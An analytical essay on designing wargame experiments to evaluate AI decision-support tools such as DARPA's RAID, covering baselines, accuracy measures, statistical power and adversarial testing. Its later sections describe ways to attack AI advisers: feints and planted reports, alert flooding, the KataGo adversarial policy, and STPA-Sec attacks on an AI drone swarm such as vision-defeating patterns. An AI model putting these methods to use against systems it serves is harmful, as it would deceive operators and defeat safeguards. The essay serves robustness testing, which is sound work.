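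It is also unclear whether the extra staff helped the commander. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, report that RAID's human staffs often fixed on a pattern they had seen before and discounted evidence against it. The more the staff collaborated, the less accurate their picture of the enemy tended to be. The researchers suggest that collaboration used up attention, though difficult battles may simply have caused more discussion. In one experiment from another DARPA programme, MDC2, three of seven episodes of collaboration improved the participants' understanding, two distracted the decision-maker from something more important, and two reinforced a mistake.

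If a staff can hinder a commander, a tool could outperform the staff and still be no better than leaving the commander alone. Conversely, a tool that loses narrowly to four experts might still greatly help a company commander who has nobody to advise him.

The sizes of the two staffs also affect how large a staff reduction the experiment can show. Kott and Ownby originally intended to compare one or two people using RAID with five to seven people without it, so a draw would have shown a reduction of at least three people. Their diagram of the April 2005 experiment shows two people with RAID and four without, and a draw between those staffs would have shown a reduction of only two.

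### Other baselines

The right baseline depends on the decision the test is meant to inform. Suppose Blue's average score is 60 when the commander works alone, 68 with the Army's existing software, 70 with a human staff and 72 with a new tool. The tool adds 12 points for a commander who has no support, but only four for one who already has the existing software. A buyer considering replacing that software should ask whether four points justify the cost of retraining. For an organisation that wants to release staff officers for other work, the comparison with the human staff matters most.

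The most realistic baseline for the commanders in the RAID games is working alone. Existing software is harder to use as a fair baseline, because players may have years of practice with it and only days with the tool being tested. The US Air Force's DASH trials used the operators' normal methods as their baseline, which similarly allows a comparison with current practice.

Another option is a placebo, a tool that gives plausible but uninformative advice. Kass mentions placebos in drug research as one way to isolate the cause of a result. In a wargame, a placebo could display predictions generated for a different battle on the same map, with the same graphics and timing as the real tool. If Blue scored 64 with the placebo, then four points of the new tool's 12-point gain could come from having an adviser at all, and the other eight from what the tool got right.

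RAID could plausibly have helped commanders by prompting them to think, rather than by predicting well. Waldo Freeman, a retired major general who advised the programme, said that RAID "helps stimulate the human cognitive process" and helps commanders under pressure think about the problem. Software with mediocre predictions could do that if its map overlay reminded a busy commander to check his exposed flank, and DARPA could then have got much of the benefit from a checklist.

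A placebo could make Blue do worse than it would with no tool, for example if a false prediction of an attack from the north draws the reserve there. The real tool would then seem more useful than it is. Including games in which the commander works alone would reveal this. Players may also recognise the placebo after a few bad predictions and stop looking at it. The organisers should tell players in advance that some games will contain uninformative advice, without saying which, although the warning could make them trust the real tool less as well.

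*Managing the Complexity of Collaborative Simulation-Based Human-in-the-Loop Experimentation* (Prochnow and Portigue, 2021) draws on more than 60 experiments at MITRE, an American research organisation. Prochnow and Portigue suggest that organisers who can't devote a game to the baseline could use existing knowledge or set target scores in advance. This saves time, but a score from earlier games may reflect an easier Red cell or a different version of the simulator.

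Each extra baseline leaves fewer games per group. Thirty games allow 15 each for a tool and a human staff, but only six each if the organisers add a placebo, existing software and a commander working alone. Six games per group would probably be too few to detect a difference of a few points. It is usually better to choose the one or two baselines that matter to the decision and run enough games with those.

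### Choosing and training the players

In the RAID games that Kott and Milks describe, the Blue commanders were active or retired Army officers, from captains to lieutenant colonels. Their staffs ranged from senior non-commissioned officers to majors. An American company commander is usually a captain, so some of these commanders were considerably more senior than the tool's likely users. An officer with 20 years' experience may need less help, or may be quicker to notice a bad recommendation. Results from lieutenant colonels may therefore understate or overstate how much the tool would help captains.

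Prochnow and Portigue recommend recruiting people who would eventually use the system, and they want participants who are open-minded and not attached to old technologies. Choosing open-minded participants makes sense when the aim is to find good ways of using a new tool, but it can bias a comparison. Someone keen on AI may concentrate harder in the test games than in the control games, and having the same person play both does not remove this effect. A fairer sample would include ordinary officers and some sceptics.

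Participants should stay for the whole experiment, because the effect of replacing a player partway through can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Prochnow and Portigue also advise telling participants that the experiment is assessing the concept, not them, since people who think they are being graded may avoid risks. In the RAID games, a commander worried about being graded might have kept all his teams around the four buildings rather than try a bolder plan that the software recommended.

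If a commander spends his first three test games learning to use a new tool, his scores will reflect how much training he had. Kass writes that the main lesson of most military experiments is that the new capability was not ready, and he gives undertrained players as one reason. Each RAID experiment took about four weeks, half of it for play and the rest for installing and testing equipment and training the participants.

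The control group needs training as well. Four capable officers who have just met may lose to a tool because they have not yet settled who watches which part of the map. One remedy is to give both groups practice games, on scenarios that won't appear in the test, until their scores stop improving.

Red has to be equally well prepared. If Red is weak, Blue can win comfortably with either adviser, which hides the difference between them. Bradford and Gellert, who have taken part in several US Army concept experiments, list a well-resourced, adaptive opposing force among the basic requirements. RAID's Red players had trained in the usual tactics of urban insurgents.

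A skilled Red in free play also makes the scores vary more from game to game. Kass describes a trade-off in which tighter control makes an effect easier to detect, while free play makes the result more relevant to real operations. Organisers can reduce the variation by scripting Red or by playing more games, and playing more games is better for a tool that is supposed to anticipate a thinking enemy.

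## Measuring whether the tool helped

The number of games a test needs depends on what the organisers measure. They can check whether the tool's advice was accurate, whether the commander made better decisions with it, or whether Blue did better in the battle. A tool may do well on one measure and badly on another.

Ownby and Kott describe a game in which RAID labelled a Red team on Blue's flank as "cowardly". The Blue commander kept advancing without reinforcing that flank, and the team never attacked. The organisers could check such labels against the emotions they had assigned to some Red teams. Judging the commander's decision is harder, because Blue may have been lucky. Suppose Blue would have lost 5 points through delay by reinforcing the flank, and 30 points if Red had attacked it while it was open. Leaving it open was right only if the chance of an attack was below one in six. A commander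 who left it open when the chance was one in three would be making a mistake, but two times out of three no attack would come.

NATO's *Code of Best Practice for C2 Assessment*, a guide to evaluating command and control systems, similarly separates measures of how a system performs, how it affects command, and how well the force carries out its mission. According to NATO, decision quality is hard to evaluate objectively except through outcomes, though evaluators can also examine how people reached the decision or ask experts to judge it. Experts who know how the battle ended tend to judge the decision by the result, so they should rate it before they learn the outcome.

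Accurate information doesn't guarantee a good decision. In MDC2, the other DARPA programme, commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, according to Kott and colleagues. Some overestimated the threat and slowed down to gather more information, while others underestimated it and ran into the enemy unprepared. A tool can also be accurate on average but miss the information that matters most. If it locates 19 Red teams to within a few metres but misses the twentieth, which is covering the only bridge, Blue may still lose the battle.

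In the RAID games, Blue tended to score higher when its estimates of Red were more accurate, but accuracy may not have caused all of the improvement. A Red force that moves into the open by mistake is easier both to find and to beat, and a Blue force that is winning can see more of the map. To measure the effect of accuracy itself, organisers could add errors of a known size to the tool's estimates in randomly chosen games and see how far Blue's score fell.

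### Two definitions of accuracy

Kott and Milks give two definitions of a valid estimating tool. The simpler one sets a fixed limit on its error:

P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ

S is Red's actual situation and S′ is the tool's estimate of it. The tool passes if its error is smaller than δ with a probability greater than θ. Organisers might, for example, require errors of less than 100 metres more than 80 per cent of the time. Kott and Milks prefer the definition in the previous section, which replaces δ with the staff's error, |S − S″|.

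This second definition counts how often the tool beats the staff but ignores the size of the difference. Suppose a tool is 10 metres more accurate than the staff in nine estimates out of ten and a kilometre less accurate in the tenth. The tool passes with θ at 0.8, although the tenth estimate could send the reserve to the wrong end of town.

Kott and Milks also assume that deception misleads the tool and the staff about equally. If D stands for Red's attempts to disguise its situation, F for the tool and G for the staff, the assumption is:

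|F(D(S)) − G(D(S))| < ε

This has to hold for every situation and every deception by Red. If it does, the two estimates differ by at most ε, and so do their errors.

The assumption offers little protection in practice. If ε is small, neither adviser can be much better than the other, so there is little to test. But Ownby and Kott report that in 2005 the staff's predictions of Red's movements had, on average, twice the error of RAID's. If ε is large enough to allow such a difference, it is also large enough for a deception to reverse it.

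Suppose the tool's error in ordinary play is 80 metres and the staff's is 110. Red then notices that the tool treats every parked vehicle as real, while the staff distrust vehicles that never move. Red puts a dozen dummies in an orchard, which raises the tool's error to 900 metres but the staff's to only 130. How the tool compares with the staff now depends on whether Red knows the trick. The second definition was supposed to remove that dependence. Neither definition measures exploitability, which is how much worse Blue does against the opponent best able to beat it than it would with optimal play.

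### How close RAID came

To use either definition, the organisers had to reduce the difference between two maps, each showing about 20 Red teams, to a single number. Kott and Milks found the Prohorov metric, a standard mathematical distance, too hard to compute for this problem. The Lp norms, another family of measures, meant little to military experts. Kott and Milks therefore adapted circular error probable, which measures a weapon's precision as the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the shots land. For RAID, analysts imagined a circle around every estimated position and enlarged all the circles until they contained half of Red's actual positions, so a smaller radius meant a better estimate.

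Officers understood this measure immediately, but it leaves out the worse half of the estimate. Suppose a tool places ten teams within 40 metres of their true positions and misses the other ten by 600 metres, while a staff places all 20 with errors of about 90 metres. The tool gets the better score, 40 against the staff's 90, although most commanders would rather have the staff's map. If the circles had to contain 60 per cent of the teams, the tool's score would be 600. Kott and Milks acknowledge that a change from 50 to 60 per cent could significantly alter the conclusions, and that their measure is not a true metric. It can also reward guessing, since circles around 100 guesses will usually cover half the enemy at a smaller radius than circles around 20. Organisers can prevent this by fixing the number of positions each adviser may mark.

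RAID did considerably better than the staff by this measure. The radius was 76 metres or less for 60 per cent of RAID's estimates, and 115 metres or less for 60 per cent of the staff's. A circle with a radius of 76 metres covers about 1.8 hectares and one with a radius of 115 metres about 4.2, so the difference would matter to soldiers searching a city. RAID's estimates were within 50 metres 33.9 per cent of the time, and the staff's 9.6 per cent.

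These percentages may be based on far fewer independent estimates than the system logged. It recorded RAID's estimates every minute, so a two-hour game would produce about 120 of them, and 15 games about 1,800. But if RAID puts a hidden team in the wrong building for half an hour, the log contains 30 copies of one mistake. When m estimates from the same game have a correlation of r with each other, they are worth only m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With r at 0.5, the 120 estimates from a game are worth about two, and the 1,800 are worth about 30.

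The same problem arises in tests of language models, where several questions may concern the same passage of text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores in the same group. (A standard error is the typical gap between a measured average and the true one.) On one reading test, the clustered standard error was three times as large as the one calculated by treating every score as independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 per cent too small.

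RAID's advantage in accuracy would probably still be statistically significant after the correction. With 15 games on each side and a correlation of 0.5, a gap as large as the one between 33.9 and 9.6 per cent would arise by chance about one time in 50. With ten games on each side, or a higher correlation, the result would be borderline.

In the 2005 experiments, RAID usually identified demoralised Red teams 10 to 15 minutes before the staff did. RAID spotted four of Red's nine feints and the staff spotted three, a difference that Ownby and Kott accept is not statistically significant. The number of false alarms matters too, because a tool that called every movement a feint would have caught all nine.

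A test with many measures will usually have at least one that favours the tool. If a tool is no better than a staff on five independent measures, and the organisers test each at the 5 per cent level, at least one has a 23 per cent chance of showing a significant difference. *evalci* (2026) describes software for evaluating language models that corrects for this across every comparison, including any a researcher might prefer not to report. Wargame organisers can get much the same protection by naming one main measure before play begins.

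### The battle scores

RAID's main measure of success was Blue's operational score, which combined progress towards the objective, Red fighters killed, and the avoidance of Blue and civilian casualties. The organisers adjusted the weights for each type of mission and asked operational experts to review them.

The weights given to each measure can decide which adviser scores higher overall. Suppose a tool raises Blue's score for speed by 10 points but lowers its score for avoiding casualties by 6. If the two count equally, Blue gains 2 points overall. If avoiding casualties counts for 70 per cent of the total, Blue loses 1.2 points. Organisers should therefore settle the weights before the first game and report the components separately, so that readers can apply different weights.

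In the second experiment of 2005, Blue averaged 75.5 points with RAID and 72.3 with the human staff over nine pairs of games. Ownby and Kott give a standard deviation of 10 points and a "statistical significance" of 81 per cent. Over both experiments, RAID won 11 of the 18 pairs.

A sign test uses only the number of wins. If the choice of adviser made no difference, each pair would be like a coin toss, and 18 tosses produce 11 or more heads 24 per cent of the time, so the one-sided p-value is 0.24. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, and RAID would have needed 13 wins to reach that.

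A t-test also uses the size of the wins. If the 10 points are the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, the average difference has a standard error of 10/√9, or about 3.3 points. Dividing the 3.2-point advantage by this gives a t-value of 0.96. If RAID and the staff were equally good, nine pairs would give a value at least this high about 18 per cent of the time. That corresponds to 82 per cent confidence, so Ownby and Kott's 81 per cent is probably a one-sided confidence level calculated this way. By convention, it would have to be at least 95 per cent for the result to count as statistically significant. The 95 per cent confidence interval for RAID's effect runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 10.9.

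Ownby and Kott nevertheless claim "statistically significant evidence" that RAID's predictions were as accurate and effective as the staff's, and on average more effective. The battle scores do not establish that RAID was more effective, but they better support the claim that it was as effective as the staff, which was all the programme's key goal required. At the one-sided 95 per cent level, they rule out a loss of more than about 3 points.

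Whether that counts as a draw depends on how large a loss the Army would have tolerated. The nine pairs would have been enough to show a draw if the organisers had decided in advance to treat any loss of less than 5 points as one, but not if they had set the limit at 2 points. Setting the limit in advance matters because someone who chooses it after seeing the scores can make almost any tool pass. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a method in which the researcher sets the limits before the test.

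### How many games a test needs

If RAID's true advantage was 3.2 points, an experiment with nine pairs had only about a one-in-seven chance of finding a significant difference at the usual two-sided 5 per cent level. The advantage would have had to be almost 11 points for the experiment to have a good chance of detecting it.

Organisers can calculate the number of pairs they need beforehand. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of d at the two-sided 5 per cent level, the approximate formula is:

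n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the differences within pairs, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of size d. With σ at 10 and d at 3.2, the test needs about 77 pairs, or 154 games. The RAID teams played two or three games a day, so this would take some 60 days of play. But RAID ran an experiment of 20 to 30 games only about every six months, so the test would have taken three or four years, about as long as the whole programme.

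This estimate is uncertain because nine pairs give only a rough idea of the spread. A true standard deviation anywhere from about 7 to 19 points could plausibly have produced the 10 that Ownby and Kott report, so the number of pairs needed could be anywhere from 35 to 280. A short pilot is useful for finding faults in the procedure, but it is not a reliable basis for deciding exactly how many games to play.

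They also have to choose d, the difference they want to detect. It should be the smallest gain that would change the decision, which may differ from the gain an earlier experiment found. If the Army would adopt a tool only for an improvement of 10 points, ten pairs are enough. If it would adopt one for 3 points because the software also frees four officers for other work, it needs the larger test or a way to learn more from each game.

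Few wargames are nearly this large. A 2026 War on the Rocks article on analytic wargames, which are designed like scientific experiments, reports that most of the games examined did not adequately quantify statistical significance or include enough control games. It also warns that repetition doesn't remove bias. A RAID experiment with 77 pairs would still have favoured RAID if, for example, filling in forms slowed the human staff down.

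### Pairing and replaying

Pairing is the easiest way to reduce the number of games. If scores with either adviser have a standard deviation of 10 points and the two scores in a pair have a correlation of r, the variance (squared standard deviation) of their difference is 2 × 100 × (1 − r). If the games are unrelated, r is zero and the organisers need 154 games with each adviser to detect a 3.2-point difference. They need only 77 if r is 0.5, and 31 if r is 0.8. Miller recommends pairing for the same reason when comparing language models, which tend to do badly on the same questions.

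Where pairing is impractical, organisers can estimate how hard each mission is and adjust the scores. One method is to run each mission in simulation a few hundred times without human players, using the same simple automated tactics each time, and see how Blue usually does. If the scores from these runs correlate at 0.6 with those of human commanders, the adjustment removes 36 per cent of the variance and reduces the number of games needed by about the same proportion. The adjustment adds little to a well-paired design, because pairing has already cancelled out most of the difference in difficulty.

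Evaluators could also save a position mid-game and play on from it several times, with the tool and with the staff. This resembles asking a language model the same question repeatedly. Miller divides the variance of the results into two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers, and shows that repetition reduces only the second. In his example, asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but further repetition can never cut it by more than two-thirds.

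In a wargame, whether replaying positions saves time depends on how long each game takes. Suppose the difference between the tool and the staff has a variance of 100, of which 40 comes from the choice of position and 60 from luck within the game. Playing each position twice with each adviser lowers the variance to 70, so the organisers need 54 positions instead of 77. But each position now takes four games instead of two, so the total rises from 154 games to 216. If every game takes two hours, the organisers would do better to use new positions than to replay old ones.

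Replays become worthwhile when they are short. If Blue must decide within 20 minutes whether to commit its reserve, a team could replay that decision perhaps a dozen times in a day. Each replay would directly test the tool's advice at an important moment. Organisers could also judge the decision itself by playing the position out several times with the reserve sent north and several times with it sent south. The average results would show which order was better, even if the commander who gave it in the original game was unlucky.

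Short replays miss the harm from errors that build up over a whole battle. Organisers who save only positions where the tool seemed impressive will overstate its value, but they could avoid this by saving the position at fixed times, such as every 30 minutes. Players remember what happened last time, so new players should take over on both sides. The analysis should treat all replays from one game as a single cluster.

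### Removing luck from the score

Poker researchers have a similar problem, because good players often lose to lucky cards. In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, yet the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to get firmer conclusions from fewer hands by subtracting luck from the score.

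The method needs a formula that estimates how well a player is likely to do from any position. Whenever chance affects the game, the analyst uses the formula to calculate the average value of all the possible results, then subtracts the value of the result that occurred. The analyst adds this difference to the player's final score to correct for luck.

Suppose that in a wargame Red fires a rocket at a Blue vehicle, with a 25 per cent chance of a hit. The formula predicts that Blue will end with 50 points after a hit and 74 after a miss, so Blue's expected score before the shot is 68. The analyst adds 18 points to Blue's final score if the rocket hits, to make up for the bad luck, and subtracts 6 if it misses. Over many shots these corrections average zero, since a quarter of 18 equals three-quarters of 6.

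They would still average zero if the predictions of 50 and 74 were wrong, as long as the 25 per cent was right and the analyst had chosen the formula beforehand. The method therefore doesn't favour either side on average. A good formula removes much of the luck, but a poor one removes little and can add noise.

AIVAT also corrects for luck in the players' own choices. A good poker program bluffs at random with certain probabilities, and if researchers know those probabilities, they can correct for the luck of when it bluffs as they do for the luck of the cards. In computer matches of no-limit Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the results by about 68 per cent, enough to reach the same conclusion with a tenth of the hands.

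Correcting a result with AIVAT can reverse the apparent outcome. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reviews a match of 10,000 hands between the program Pluribus and human professionals. Before correction, Pluribus had lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand, with a standard error of 88. After correction, it had gained an average of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25.

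Organisers of a wargame between human commanders can't get the full benefit of this, because nobody knows how likely a commander was to make a given decision, such as sending his reserve north. They can correct only for chance events such as hits and breakdowns. This works in a simulator like RAID's, which takes the odds from tables, but not when an umpire decides the results by judgement.

Correcting for chance events alone reduces the number of games needed by much less. In Burch and colleagues' matches it cut the standard deviation by 18 per cent, which would bring the 77 pairs down to about 52. Kim and Sandholm tried several versions on the Pluribus hands without using the program's own probabilities. An established method lowered the standard error only from 88 to 85, equivalent to needing about 7 per cent fewer hands. Their new method, which gives less weight to hands where the formula's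 estimates are less certain, lowered it to 75, equivalent to about 27 per cent fewer hands, at the risk of a small bias. With reductions of this size, RAID would need 56 to 72 pairs. Battles may involve more or less luck than poker, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Kim and Sandholm also show how easily an analyst could abuse the method. They adjusted the formula after seeing the hands and produced overwhelming statistical evidence that every player in the Pluribus match had won, and equally strong evidence that every player had lost. They conclude that analysts must finalise the formula before they see the data. In a wargame, the organisers could develop the formula from practice games and give a copy to the control cell before the first test game, along with the scoring weights and the rules for discarding games.

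## How opposing players find a tool's weak points

In the 2005 RAID games, the Red cell did not know whether Blue had the software, so it had no reason to look for tricks that would work specifically against software. Games with a blind Red like this one measure a tool's ordinary performance, meaning how well Blue does against an enemy who is trying to win but not trying to beat the tool. If Red is informed, meaning it knows about the tool and has prepared against it, the games measure robustness, or how much of the ordinary performance remains once the enemy adapts.

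A test needs both a blind Red and an informed Red. With only a blind Red, the organisers might approve a tool that fails a month into a war, once the enemy has worked out how it behaves. If they used only an informed Red, they might reject a tool that would have helped a great deal during that first month, and they couldn't tell whether a low score came from a generally poor tool or from a single weakness that Red had found.

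Some robustness tests have no opponent. Chen and Chu, in *Large Language Models in Wargaming*, used GPT-4 to advise the player of a Blue aircraft attacking a Red command building in a commercial wargame. They then misspelt words, added strings of nonsense and changed nautical miles to millimetres. GPT-4 corrected every error, and Chen and Chu report "complete resilience". This is reassuring about accidental errors, but an enemy's false report would be properly spelt and use the right units. GPT-4 could use general knowledge to correct the range of a Patriot missile, but not to work out where Red had hidden a launcher.

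### How much Red knows

Informed Reds can know very different amounts about Blue's tool. A Red that doesn't know about the tool fights as it would against any commander. If it learns only that Blue has a tool, it can guess that the tool shares common software weaknesses and, for instance, attack in a way that no training manual describes. If it also knows the tool's inputs, it can choose what to hide. For example, if the tool uses drone video but not what civilians tell Blue's patrols, Red has a reason to worry more about being seen by the drone than by civilians.

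If Red can see the tool's past advice, it can look for patterns. After comparing 30 old recommendations with maps of the battles, Red may notice that the tool nearly always recommends sending the reserve towards the largest visible group. If Red has a copy of the tool, it can test this idea by trying 20 versions of a feint in an afternoon, then use the best one in the game.

An enemy could learn all this in a long war, from prisoners, leaked documents or a captured laptop. Organisers should give Red its information in stages, because players cannot forget what they have learned. Blue can also use the stages to learn what to protect. If Blue's score holds up until Red has a copy of the tool, guarding the copies is worth considerable effort. If the score falls as soon as Red knows the inputs, secrecy will probably not protect the tool, since an enemy can often guess the inputs.

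### What Red can try

Kott and Milks distinguish information that Red can hardly affect, such as maps and the positions of Blue's units, from information that Red can distort, such as sightings of Red's fighters and estimates of their morale and plans. Red can hide some facts and display false ones to push the tool's estimate towards an error that Red can partly predict. Such an error is more useful to Red than a random one because Red can have troops ready to exploit it.

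The simplest method is hiding. Red can move through buildings, or keep its best unit out of sight until Blue has committed the reserve. Red can also feint, making a real movement to mislead Blue about its plans. False reports may not need any troops. A planted phone call about trucks to the north could be enough if the tool gives it the same weight as a patrol's sighting. Another method is to trigger so many alerts that Blue's commander stops reading them. If the tool learns during play, Red can try to corrupt what it learns.

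Unusual tactics, like those of the Red commander in the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002, exploit gaps in the tool's data or rules. If the developers assumed that insurgents withdraw after an ambush, Red can stay and fight. Red can also exploit good advice if it is predictable. One covered street may be the safest way south, but if the tool recommends it every time, Red can put a bomb there.

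Of the nine feints reported in 2005, RAID spotted four and the staff spotted three, a difference too small to show which adviser was better. With seven detections, one adviser had to come out ahead, and if the two were equally good, it would have been RAID half the time. If the true detection rates were four in nine and three in nine, a test would need about 300 feints per adviser to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Ownby and Kott do not say whether each adviser faced all nine feints or whether the nine include both kinds of game, so even the detection rates are uncertain.

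The Red players who made these feints also did not know whether they were facing RAID, and both sides could see every unit. If Red had known it was facing RAID, it would have tried to find out which feints RAID missed and repeated those.

### The best possible opponent

Exploitability measures the harm that the best-prepared Red could do. It is easiest to define in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Let u(b, r) be Blue's average score when Blue uses strategy b and Red uses strategy r. The value of the game, v, is the highest average score that Blue can guarantee whatever Red does. The exploitability of Blue's strategy is then:

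e(b) = v − min_r u(b, r)

The last term is the lowest average score to which any Red strategy can hold Blue.

In the earlier example of bombers choosing between two routes, a tool that picked a route at random succeeded 60 per cent of the time wherever Red put its missile battery. No other strategy can guarantee more, so v is 60. The tool that always recommended the northern route succeeded 40 per cent of the time once Red moved the battery north, so its exploitability is 20 points. But if the Red cell had put the battery in the north only half the time, that tool would have succeeded 65 per cent of the time, and the organisers would have thought it better than the random tool.

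A test therefore gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because the Red cell may have missed the strategy that would hurt Blue most. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains that computing the best reply is intractable in large games, and instead trains a program to find a good one. It also proposes judging a player by how hard it is for an opponent to learn to exploit it. If two tools would fail equally badly against the right strategy, but a Red cell needs an afternoon to find that strategy for the first tool and three months for the second, the second tool is safer to use in a war.

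Wargames do not fit this theory exactly. Nobody knows the value of v for an urban battle, so organisers can measure how much an informed Red lowers Blue's score but not how far Blue is from optimal play. Real enemies also have aims of their own. A Red cell that sacrifices all its fighters to fool the tool may have found a genuine flaw, but the flaw matters less if no real enemy would accept those losses.

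### A flaw in a superhuman program

The clearest demonstration that a very strong program can have such a flaw comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available. They trained a second program, an adversary, on games against fixed copies of KataGo, starting with early, weak versions. The adversary could submit any position to KataGo's neural network and see the output, but could not see the network's internal values.

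The first adversary got KataGo to end games too early. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained a new adversary, which found a different flaw. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. When KataGo searches 4,096 positions before each move, it is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary beat it in 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour a move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72 per cent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

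The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only because KataGo badly misevaluates the rings. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, then learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. The expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose.

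KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of its many users had exploited these flaws before. Strong players can use a program for years without finding a weakness that a deliberate search would reveal. The officer who most often beats a human staff may not be the best person to find a tool's weak points, so the Red cell should also include someone who understands the software and is willing to try moves that look foolish.

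Red may not need a copy of the exact tool either. The adversary beat two other superhuman programs without practising against them, though it won only 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of the games. People who understood the trick did better, and have used it to beat several top programs. Similarly, an enemy might rehearse against a commercial language model that resembles the one in Blue's tool.

Six retired officers can play far fewer games than the adversary did, so organisers can have a program search for tricks in a fast simulation. The Red cell can then learn the most promising ones, much as the Go expert learned from the adversary.

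There is some evidence that military software has similar weaknesses. Dabholkar (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, tested AI agents that commanded Blue in simulated battles and found that small changes to their input could make them perform badly. Partly trained agents seemed to resist noise better than fully trained ones, so further training does not necessarily make an agent more robust. But these attacks altered the agents' data directly. A Red cell usually has to try to mislead Blue's sensors through its actions on the battlefield, so its task is closer to that of the Go adversary, which could only make legal moves.

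### When a commander makes the decision

KataGo plays its own moves, but a decision-support system only gives advice, so Red's trick works only if the commander also accepts the bad advice. This can protect Blue, because a commander may see a danger that the tool has missed, just as even novices can learn to defend against the ring attack. If a trick fools the tool in eight attempts out of ten and the commander rejects the bad advice in half of those cases, the trick works four times out of ten. However, the commander might reject bad advice less often if the screen showed 99 per cent confidence, as KataGo's estimates did.

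Red can also target the commander. It can cause three false alarms on the southern road so that the commander ignores a fourth alarm, which is real. The tool is right about the final attack, but Blue still loses because Red has damaged the commander's trust in it. Observers should therefore record separately whether a trick changed the tool's output, whether it changed the commander's decision and whether it hurt Blue. The 2005 rule that commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations would have made this hard to study, since it gave them little chance to reject an error.

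### Using hazard analysis to choose attacks

A Red cell with a few days to prepare can't try everything, but it can choose what to try by starting with the damage it wants to cause and working backwards. Safety engineers do something similar in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). According to SEI Webcasts (2026), a series from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, engineers use STPA to look for design flaws and unsafe interactions as well as failures of single components.

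The analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to those losses. Next they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that create a hazard, including commands that come too late or not at all. In STPA-Sec, the security version of this method, they then examine how an attacker could cause these actions.

In the town example, the loss is the town, and the hazard is that the reserve is in the wrong place when Red attacks. The commander could cause this by sending the reserve north or by sending it south too late. Red then lists what might lead the tool to recommend either mistake and the commander to accept it, and can try each item on the list as an attack.

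*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a wargame about drones guarding a military base, in which both sides used this method. An AI agent allowed one person to supervise the whole swarm. Red knew only some details of the system, so it listed the functions any such system would need, such as planning a mission, avoiding obstacles and recognising things worth reporting. Blue's system performed all the functions on Red's list.

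Red proposed 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant. Blue had failed to anticipate 11, and 10 at least partly succeeded. In one attack, Red's troops disguised themselves as Blue's. This failed because Blue's troops wore machine-readable tags. In another, Red created ambiguous signals away from the real threat. This worked because the drone automatically left its route to investigate, and Blue had no defence. A third used printed patterns to stop the computer vision model from recognising people. Blue had considered defences, but Walsh and colleagues concluded that only a practical test could show whether they would work.

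This suggests it would be sensible for analysts to settle the easy cases on paper and for the Red cell to spend its playing time on the uncertain ones. The success rate is less informative, because the teams apparently judged the attacks against Blue's planned defences without flying any drones. It also helps to have two teams do the analysis separately. Red's list of hazards included the possibility of a drone becoming uncontrollable, which Blue's list left out.

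Hazard analysis also leads Red to look beyond the AI model. Walsh and colleagues cite *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) for the criticism that people who attack generative AI to find its flaws concentrate on the model and rarely connect those flaws to real harm. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that such testing overlooks the people and technology around the model. In the drone game, several attacks, such as draining a drone's battery, flooding the network or overwhelming the operator with alerts from many drones, had little to do with the model's accuracy.

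### Is the tool to blame?

An informed Red may beat Blue only because it has had extra time to study the map and rehearse, which would help it against any adviser. Organisers can separate this advantage from a weakness in the tool by playing four groups of games. The scores below are hypothetical.

| Blue's adviser | Blue's score against a blind Red | Blue's score against an informed Red | Loss |
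|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 75 | 63 | 12 |
| Human staff | 72 | 70 | 2 |

Red's preparation lowers Blue's score by 12 points when Blue uses the tool but by only 2 when Blue relies on the staff, so the loss specific to the tool is 10 points. The tool scores 3 points better than the staff against an uninformed Red and 7 points worse against an informed one. The tool-specific loss would be close to zero if deception misled the tool and the staff about equally, as Kott and Milks assume.

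What the result means depends on how Red prepares for the staff games. If Red uses the tricks it devised for the tool, the 2-point loss measures how well those tricks work on people. But a human staff may have other habits that Red could find and exploit with different tricks. When the aim is to choose between the tool and the staff, Red should spend as much time studying the staff as studying the tool.

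Once a Red cell has been informed, it can't play blind again, so it must play the blind games first or a different cell must play them. Either way, the informed Red may be more practised or more skilled than the blind one. Any such difference affects the scores with both advisers, so it should largely cancel out if each cell faces the tool and the staff equally often.

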